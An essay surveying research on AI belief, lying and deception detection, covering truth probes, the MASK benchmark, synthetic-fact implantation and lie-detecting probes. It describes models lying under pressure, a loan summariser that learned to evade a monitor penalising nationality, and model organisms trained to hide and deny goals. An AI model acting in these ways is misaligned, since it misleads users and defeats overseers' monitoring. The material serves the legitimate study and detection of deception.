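A comparison with random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It shows whether training made a difference, but not which of several explanations is correct. Researchers can test narrower questions with other controls, for instance by randomising a single block of the network or comparing the finished model with an earlier stage of its training.

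#### When the causal-abstraction test becomes trivial

Interchange interventions can also produce false positives. They require an alignment map, which specifies how the algorithm's intermediate values correspond to the model's activations. The map can be a single direction or a very complicated function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that the test becomes trivial if the map is unrestricted.

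For example, if a network's activations differ for every input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover A and B from them and calculate "A and B" itself. When the test changes a value, the map can produce activations that lead to the algorithm's output. The network may therefore pass the test even though the map does the calculation. In experiments, non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights.

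Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this problem, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. If it doesn't, the test may miss a real mechanism. Researchers can partly address this trade-off by running the same test on random networks. A score of 90 per cent from a trained model is weak evidence if the same type of map scores 85 per cent on random networks, and much stronger evidence if it scores 50. Even then, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, an incompatible algorithm might score just as highly.

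### What a claim should state in advance

Researchers can choose among so many layers, directions and measures that some combination is likely to look successful. Eftekharizadeh therefore fixed the tests and the standard for passing them before looking at the final data. The experiment concerned an issue raised by the hint experiments. When a model explains an answer that a hint has changed, the model may draw on its internal record of the hint or invent a plausible reason from the answer alone.

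Each multiple-choice question included a hint that an expert had chosen a certain option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, the hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain that choice. Two of them attributed the answer to the expert in less than 2 per cent of their explanations, and the third did so in 6.4 per cent. But a model could use the hint without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence in the activations.

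For each kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh used a control that imitates the test but removes the information in question:

| Favourable result | Another possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Use similar components from the same layers |
| Activations saved while the model was answering change its explanation | Any inserted activations would change it | Insert activations saved with a different hint |
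| A direction reveals which option the expert named | The model doesn't use the direction | Fit a direction in the same way with scrambled labels |

In one model, inserting activations from the answering stage shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the measure used. As a control, inserting activations from a run with a different hint shifted it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on the hint's content.

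Eftekharizadeh's procedure suggests that, before the final test, researchers should write down:

- the exact claim, and the models and prompts it covers
- where they will intervene, chosen without looking at the effects of intervening there
- the control, and how far the result must exceed it
- which data they will keep for the final test
- what result would count against the claim.

We can apply this to the claim that Llama-3.2-3B uses its record of which option the expert named when it explains its answer. The record was easy to find, since a direction fitted to some of the questions predicted the activations for others with an R² of 0.955, where 1 would be perfect. Removing this direction changed the probabilities for the first word of the explanation only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the hint did. The effect was statistically clear, and larger than that of a random direction with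 similar statistical properties.

The claim was falsifiable because Eftekharizadeh had set a limit on the following ratio:

share reproduced = size of the effect with scrambled labels ÷ size of the effect with the real labels

The claim could hold only if the scrambled direction reproduced less than 50 per cent of the effect, judged by the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The scrambled direction reproduced between 61 and 76 per cent, so the claim failed. The edits were similar in size in both cases, so a larger edit in the control doesn't explain the failure.

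A claim should also be reproducible. The failure recurred in three repetitions with different scrambled labels. Researchers also need to keep some data for a final test. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the hint direction had an effect of 0.18 per cent on the questions used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but on the final questions the estimate was −0.06 per cent and the interval included zero.

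Llama-3.2-1B did pass a related test, where Eftekharizadeh swapped the hint information instead of removing it. But the swap changed the activations about three times as much as the control with scrambled labels and about twelve times as much as the random direction did. The larger edit might account for the larger effect.

Finally, a claim should lead to predictions that would be surprising if the claim were false. Even if the whole 0.28 per cent effect in Llama-3.2-3B had been specific to the hint, it would have been almost useless for predicting what the model would write. Despite the failed test, the model could still be using the hint in another layer or in a form that a single direction can't capture.

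When the expert in this experiment named a different option, the expert also stopped agreeing with the answer the model was explaining. A better test would also have to separate these two changes. An investigator could do this by comparing two hints that name different options, neither of which is the model's answer.

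## What it would be for a model to believe something

Suppose a model tells a user that Lyon is the capital of France. To claim that the model knew the capital was Paris, we need an account of what it would be for the model to believe this. Philosophers offer two main kinds of account, which require different evidence.

On a representational account, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and certain effects. A model believes that Paris is the capital of France if something inside it marks that proposition as true and helps determine what it writes. On an interpretivist account, a belief is whatever we have to attribute to a system to make the best sense of its behaviour. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. For Dennett, a system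 has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way.

An interpretivist can still say that a model asserted something it didn't believe. If the model tells one user that the capital of France is Lyon, but plans journeys and answers everyone else as though it were Paris, the best interpretation may be that it believes the capital is Paris and was misleading that user. The answer to that user isn't enough to establish this, because a truthful model that believed the capital was Lyon would give the same answer.

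The accounts disagree about Block's imagined machine, which holds conversations by looking up stored replies. We could predict its replies by treating it as a believer, although nothing inside it functions as a belief. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

Neither account has to settle whether a model has a mind. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is an attitude towards a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Desire and supposition can be attitudes towards the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a broader class of generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

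### Four conditions for an internal belief

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes something by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who thinks the chance is 70 per cent can expect to earn the most by announcing 70 per cent, which gives an average of 79 cents, compared with 70 cents for announcing certainty.

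Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This was a better argument in 2024 than it is now that models run code and send emails. But researchers can inspect and change a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs there. They set four conditions, and the better an internal state meets them, the more it resembles a belief:

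| Condition | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the state is usually right about things the model should know | Compare it with settled facts | It marks "Paris is in Australia" as true |
| Coherence: related sentences get consistent values | Rephrase, negate and combine sentences | It marks both "Seven is larger than two" and "Seven is not larger than two" as true |
| Uniformity: the state works the same way across subjects | Fit a probe on one subject and try it on another | The probe works for numbers but not for cities |
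| Use: the model relies on the state to decide what to write | Change the state and see how the output changes | Marking "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false has no effect on advice about going out in the rain |

A model can meet the accuracy requirement and still have some false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement because beliefs should help explain why models do well at their tasks. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but this would be much harder to test. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because if a model tracked truth differently for every subject, researchers could not read its beliefs about a new one.

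Testing whether a model uses a belief is difficult because the belief's effect depends on the model's aims. True beliefs help an honest model inform people and a deceptive model mislead them, so the same edit to a belief could change the two models' outputs in opposite ways.

Some critics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce.

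### The search for an internal marker of truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the classifiers on some other negated sentences.

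Burns and colleagues had tried a method that needed no true-or-false labels and relied mainly on coherence. For example, it looked for a direction that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation. This method also proved fragile. Many properties other than truth are coherent in this way, including being true in some imaginary world.

Marks and Tegmark reported more encouraging results in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a linear direction. They also tested whether models use this direction, by moving activations along it and checking whether the model's judgements of "true" and "false" changed. But the direction sometimes differed between positive and negative statements about the same subject.

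In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements of both kinds. A polarity-dependent direction separates them correctly in positive statements but the wrong way round in negative ones. In a simplified version, let g be the strength of the general direction and h the strength of the polarity-dependent one. Both work on positive statements, so a probe trained only on those will use both:

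reading = g × (general component) + h × (polarity-dependent component)

| Statement | General | Polarity-dependent | Reading if g = 1, h = 2 | Reading if g = 2, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | g | h | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −g | −h | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | g | −h | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | −g | h | 3 | −3 |

A positive reading means "true". The probe is right about positive statements in both cases, but when h is larger than g, it gets every negative statement wrong.

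Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on positive statements misclassified almost all negative ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant and the probe also worked on negative statements. The two directions therefore seem to describe a stage in the model's processing more than a fixed feature of how it stores truth.

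Poulis and colleagues also found that truth becomes readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that telling the model to judge correctness changes the direction. Probes were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall, and did much worse when it had to calculate or count first, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

#### One direction or many

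In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind of truth didn't find it.

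The sycophancy result depends on interpreting the changed answers as lies. But the users claimed qualifications such as a doctorate in mathematics, which is some reason to trust them, so the prompts may have changed the model's beliefs instead of inducing it to lie.

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the specialised directions increased its preference for correct over incorrect answers, but the general direction reduced it. So the direction that best met the uniformity condition did worse on the use condition than most of the specialised ones. The effects were small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions trained on facts. Still, a probe that detects truth across many subjects may not be reading the state that guides the model's answers.

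### What a truth probe might be tracking instead

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry that a probe for truth might instead track something like whether experts widely believe a statement. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, where truth and expert opinion nearly always agree. Popular opinion raises the same problem. If it matches the truth on 95 of 100 test statements, a probe that tracks only popular opinion will be 95 per cent accurate.

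An investigator could try to use popular myths, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, to test whether a probe tracks what a model believes or how popular a claim is. But if the probe marks the myth as true, either it is tracking popularity or the model believes the myth. To find out which, the investigator needs other evidence of what the model believes, such as whether it relies on the myth when giving medical advice.

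Belief also differs from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purposes of a task. When ordering lunch, a conference organiser may accept that every delegate will come while believing that some won't. According to Friedman and Duede, an acceptance can influence a model's output, occur across many subjects and be reasonably coherent, so it may meet much the same conditions as a belief. The difference is that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change. If lunch cost £200 a head, the organiser might stop assuming that everyone would come, without learning anything new about the delegates.

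Beliefs may vary between contexts. Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, and that different fragments guide the person in different situations. If models are like this, we can't tell from a single reading what a model believes in general.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found large changes of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The probe then classified incorrect answers as factual and correct ones as not factual. The probe may have been tracking which answer suited the conversation.

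They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day conversations included, so that it had to separate the facts from the expected answer. The retrained probe still reversed on relevant questions after a conversation in which the model had apparently claimed to be conscious, and after another in which it had praised the spiritual power of chakras, but its readings on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

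Lampinen and colleagues think role play explains these results better than changes of belief do. The argument between the two copies supports this view, since a model's beliefs are unlikely to change every time the speaker changes. But belief fragments that depend on the role could produce the same pattern. The experimenters also took their readings after supplying the answer, so they had no straightforward way to check whether these states affect what a model says.

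### Facts implanted by training

Another way to study belief is to give a model a false one and test how closely it resembles the beliefs the model already had. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

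They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The second edited the weights directly to change particular associations. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

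They first tested whether the model would use the claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the claim through prompting or training on documents generally acted on it, while direct editing worked poorly.

The next tests challenged the claim. The experimenters told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked it to criticise a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. The results could also vary with the task. One model used the inverse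 cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues applied a standard truth probe to the models' internal activations. The probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, after both prompting and document training. But the prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged, so the probe did not detect a difference that the behavioural tests had revealed.

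A stricter probe did better. The experimenters implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts it already knew. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60, then tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the claims implanted by training on documents, however, it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

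Even a successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claim. Part of the probe responded to how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios, which is more suggestive of disbelief, because a model might represent an implanted claim as a supposition rather than a belief.

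#### Making a model believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents that each assumed one of thousands of false facts, with that fact placed before the document, and tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes went along with a false fact, but these responses rarely counted because it almost always said where the fact had come from.

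On simple questions, the share of responses showing belief rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The trained model was still more likely to back down under pressure than models trained on the particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were much more prominent when the original model processed a false fact than when the trained model did. By this measure, the trained model processed a false fact in the marked part of the prompt much as it processed a true one.

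Further training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also makes those scores harder to trust, because the model could learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more deeply. The activation measure was not part of the reward, so it is useful independent evidence. But it would miss a model that represented the fact as hypothetical without representing it as false.

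### Whether internal methods can identify beliefs

Friedman and Duede argue that current internal methods can't identify beliefs without much more varied behavioural tests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers list the features a belief should have and look for an internal state with those features.
2. Acceptances and beliefs confined to one context can have many of the same features.
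3. What distinguishes these states is how they change with the context, the evidence and the practical stakes.
4. Researchers usually train and test probes on labelled sentences, which vary none of these things.
5. So a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a belief instead of one of the other states.

Friedman and Duede compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through their electric fields. Biologists had tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that hunting involved much narrower signals, and testing with those revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They want tests that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

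The standard probe's failure to distinguish prompted claims from more firmly held ones supports Friedman and Duede's argument. But the stricter probe and the word-based measure both detected signs that a model was not treating a prompted claim as ordinary knowledge. Step 4 also describes how researchers have mostly used probes so far, and they could instead record activations while varying the evidence and the stakes. Friedman and Duede allow for this, since they criticise current methods and accept that internal research can be valuable.

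Chalmers, writing before them, gives much of the representationalist's reply. In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson allowed only behaviour as evidence, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person, so that internal evidence adds to behavioural evidence without replacing it. Chalmers proposes a similar project for AI, propositional interpretability, which would use a model's computations and its surroundings to work out its attitudes. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will achieve it.

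Chalmers says many theories of mental content rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers tested for both in a model trained on the board game Othello. They used a probe to find activity that indicated a black piece on a square. When they changed that activity to indicate a white piece, the model's moves fit the altered board.

But Chalmers concedes that there is no obvious way to use probes to identify attitudes other than belief, such as goals. An experiment like the one on Othello shows that the model uses a representation of the board, but not whether it believes the board is in that state or only assumes it for the game. To settle that, researchers would still need the kind of variation that Friedman and Duede recommend.

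The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that contrasting behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, because an internal part helps to explain a system only once researchers have shown what it contributes to the system's behaviour. They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what the direction stands for. Two researchers could agree on the direction a truth probe found and still disagree about whether it stands for truth or for popular opinion.

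For some purposes, we may not need to decide whether a model has beliefs. Friedman and Duede cite a study by Geng and colleagues in which models gave an opinion, for example on whether to ban single-use plastics, and then made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, their stated opinions and their choices shifted. A company deploying a model needs to know about such shifts, whether or not it thinks the model has beliefs.

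It takes more evidence to show that a model knowingly said something false, because the charge concerns what the model believed when it made the statement. Suppose the model says that the capital of France is Paris, then tells the user that it is Lyon, then says Paris again. It may have believed Paris throughout, or the conversation may have changed its belief and then changed it back. A probe reading taken as the model writes "Lyon" could help to decide between these, but only if the probe has already been reliable in cases where belief, acceptance and role play differ.

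## Lies and strategic statements that look reasonable

Suppose an assistant that is helping to plan a conference writes, "Most of your delegates can reach Paris by direct train." This is a sensible reason to choose Paris. But the sentence could be any of six things, depending on what lies behind it:

| What it is | What lies behind the sentence |
|---|---|
| Error | The model read an old timetable and believes it, but the trains no longer run. |
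| Hallucination | The model has no idea where the delegates live and produced a likely-sounding detail. |
| Knowing falsehood | The model has read the delegate list and believes that most people would have to change trains. |
| Misleading truth | The sentence is true, but the model believes that even more delegates have a direct train to Lyon, and leaves this out. |
| Role-play | The user asked the model to play a pushy salesman for a Paris hotel. |
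| Strategic deception | The model is trying to get the conference to Paris, and writes the sentence to make the user think Lyon is harder to reach. |

Lies and strategic statements overlap. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A model could do this with a lie or a true but misleading statement.

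Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) leaves out the intention and counts any statement that is false and that the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies "knowing falsehoods", which include true statements that the model believes to be false. If the model misreads the delegate list, concludes that most people must change trains and tells the user the opposite, it has stated a knowing falsehood even if most people do have direct trains.

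Leaving out the intention to mislead makes cases easier to label, because the investigator only has to establish what the model believed. But the label then also covers cases in which the model has no such intention.

### Why the text alone cannot settle it

The main difficulty in recognising a knowing falsehood can be set out as an argument:

1. Two models can write the same sentence after the same visible text.
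2. One of them can believe the sentence while the other believes it is false.
3. Only the second model has stated a knowing falsehood.
4. A judge who sees only the text has the same evidence in both cases, and so has no basis for different verdicts.
5. So nothing in that text separates the lie from the honest statement.

A more intelligent judge would do no better. Shown equal numbers of both cases, any judge would be right half the time on average.

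Many lies are easier to catch than this. If the delegate list is in the transcript and shows that most people would have to change trains, a careful reader can see that the model has contradicted the list. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a contextual falsehood. They call every other knowing falsehood introspective, because labelling it requires information about the model that isn't in the transcript. The argument applies to introspective falsehoods.

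One objection is that the two models might behave differently in other contexts, and this is often true. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model said it had no such information. But when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "allée", the feminine form of "went". The translation is evidence that the denial was false, and getting it didn't require looking inside the model.

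The argument is consistent with this because it concerns only what a judge can learn from one piece of text. It therefore holds on both the representational and the interpretivist accounts of belief.

Still, evidence from other contexts has limits. The investigator has to know what to try, and someone who hadn't thought of French grammar might have missed the translation test. A model keeping up a lie may give the same false answer to every question about it. Most importantly, the investigator has to assume that the model believes the same thing in both contexts.

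There is some evidence that lying involves different processing inside a model. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia. At the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, the middle layers already favoured wrong answers such as "Sydney". Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its lying to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. But those heads may mainly help the model follow the instruction to lie. A model that lies to reach some goal of its own might work differently.

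### Comparing answers with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark tries to detect lies by comparing a model's answers across contexts. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The experimenters also ask about the fact three times without the pressure, and add two indirect questions if the original question has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, the experimenters treat them as the model's belief. A judge model identifies the answer each reply gives, and the experimenters count a lie whenever the pressured answer contradicts the belief.

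This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that says under pressure that the poverty rate was 8 per cent is inaccurate but still honest if it wrongly believes that figure. If it gives the correct figure when asked neutrally and a different one in the press statement, it is accurate but dishonest.

In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all of them now old. Of the ten whose lying rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often (63 per cent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6 per cent). Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the lying rate, so it counts evasive answers as honest. A model that lies in 40 of 100 examples, evades the question in 25 and tells the truth in 35 scores 60 per cent. No model in the published comparison was explicitly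 honest in more than 46 per cent of cases.

Anthropic has used a similar procedure, in which a judge model also examines each contradiction before it counts as deception.

#### Role-play

Smith and colleagues object that a model may treat a pressure prompt as a request for fiction. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of MASK prompt, one of which gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. In one example of this type, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks after a security breach whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but its reply began, "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although an author who wrote the same scene would not be lying.

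Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models generally judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess who had written each prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. These questions may have led the models to consider realism when they otherwise wouldn't have. The stage directions in Gemini's reply are better evidence in this respect because it wrote them before anyone had asked about realism.

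Ren and colleagues anticipated some of this. They avoided placeholder names, silly examples and obvious role-play, and they report that models often admitted afterwards to having lied. They also intended MASK to measure how readily a model lies, not to label individual replies. But role-play could distort that measure too, because a model more inclined to role-play would get a worse score than an equally honest model.

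#### Prompts that change beliefs

A pressure prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. If we compare its answers with and without this prompt, Gemini seems to lie about its identity. But it was very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim, and "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a character from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the system prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about what it was, which would make its answer an honest mistake.

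MASK tries to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer. This should help with facts such as the poverty rate, because a press office's wishes give the model no reason to doubt them. It helps less when the prompt is the model's main source of information, as with questions about its own identity or instructions.

#### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

In another case, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. It knowingly stated a falsehood, but it can hardly have been trying to deceive the user, since it admitted this immediately. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to give one letter.

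### Reflex or strategy

Even a model that misleads someone may not be doing so strategically. Smith and colleagues borrow levels of deception from research on animals. In passive deception, the deceiver does nothing in particular. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a predator is watching. In conditioned deception, the deceiver responds to a cue, as when a threatened opossum plays dead. In tactical deception, it acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone's mind, like a poker player who bluffs to make an opponent fold.

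It can be hard to tell a conditioned deceiver from a tactical one. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet, then run out and play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

We could apply the same test to the sentence about trains. If the model is trying to make the user think Lyon is harder to reach, it should try something else when the user says they have just checked both timetables. If it repeats the sentence anyway, it has probably learned to recommend Paris in those words.

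Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The model might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow. A detector's success or failure on this case therefore may not show whether it can detect tactical deception.

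We can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour more easily than a language model's, because we have a good idea of what the animal wants. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations of the two can explain the same reply. Lies are also harder to detect in a chatbot. The best evidence that people are lying is often that they act against what they say, but a model that only produces text has few chances to do this. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying models that use tools, because their actions can contradict their words.

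One way to avoid questions of motive is to look for knowing falsehoods, whatever their purpose. This would initially miss misleading truths, but an investigator could then ask, "Did you leave anything out to influence my choice?" A model that had left something out would have to admit it, evade the question or state a knowing falsehood. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, though they point out that role-play and changes of belief still cause the same problems.

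### Two models that make the same denial

Hollinsworth and colleagues took this approach in the FIBS study, named after its dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- **Evidence in the context.** For example, a search result in the conversation says that the 9.15 train is cancelled.
- **A neutral answer.** The model says one thing under pressure, but says the other with high probability after the smallest edit that removes the pressure.
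- **Training.** The model does well on training data that it could predict well only by taking the statement to be true.

The training data consists of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood. All the labels rely on the first kind of evidence or on well-known facts, so they don't depend on which model reads the transcript. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, the assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says "Yes" or "No". This gives four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by checking only whether the first answer was false.

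Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that the dataset is largely artificial and that other models wrote nearly all of the text used to train each probe. Only 5.5 per cent of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

Their most powerful probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers of the model's activations over the last user message and reply. To test a reply, the experimenters add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They then calculate:

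contrast score = probe's score after "Yes" − probe's score after "No"

If the reply was a lie, "Yes" is a further falsehood and "No" is a confession, so the contrast score should be high.

To test whether the probe could detect introspective falsehoods, the experimenters used eight model organisms built from Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it denies when asked. They trained one to recommend renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company. In the crucial comparison, this model and another organism both denied having the Bird Labs goal, but only the first was lying. The experimenters removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 99.5 per cent, 94 per cent recall and 3 per cent false positives.

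AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and 99.5 per cent means that the probe gets the order wrong in about one pair in 200. Recall, the share of lies that score above the chosen cut-off, was 94 per cent. The false-positive rate, the share of honest denials that score above the same cut-off, was 3 per cent.

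The chance that a flagged denial is a lie depends on how common lies are, as well as on these figures. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 denials are lies. The probe would catch 94 of them, but it would also flag 2,997 (3 per cent) of the 99,900 honest denials. Only 94 of the 3,091 flagged denials, or 3 per cent, would be lies. If half of all denials were lies, 97 per cent of the flagged denials would be lies.

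#### Whether the probe was responding to something else

The two organisms have different weights, so in principle a probe could separate them by detecting which model it was applied to instead of detecting the lie. A second test compared the Bird Labs model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of other goals, and the AUC was 99.7 per cent. The questions in this test differ, so a probe could still succeed by detecting questions about chips.

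A third test addresses both possibilities. The Bird Labs model has its goal only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. On questions about chips, it recommended Bird Labs to 158 of 159 enterprise users and none of the 159 free users. It denied the goal to both groups, but the denial was a lie only to enterprise users. At a cut-off that gave 2 per cent false positives, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise users and 2 per cent of those to free users. A probe that merely recognised the model or the topic would have flagged both. The subject of the question may still have influenced the probe's scores, because the denials to free users tended to score higher than honest answers about other goals, with an AUC of 75 per cent.

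The other organisms were harder. The last column of the table shows the AUC when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour:

| Hidden behaviour | AUC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | AUC with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 100% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 93.5% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91.3% | 42% | 98.7% |
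| Invents citations on AI safety | 91.3% | 37% | 98.8% |
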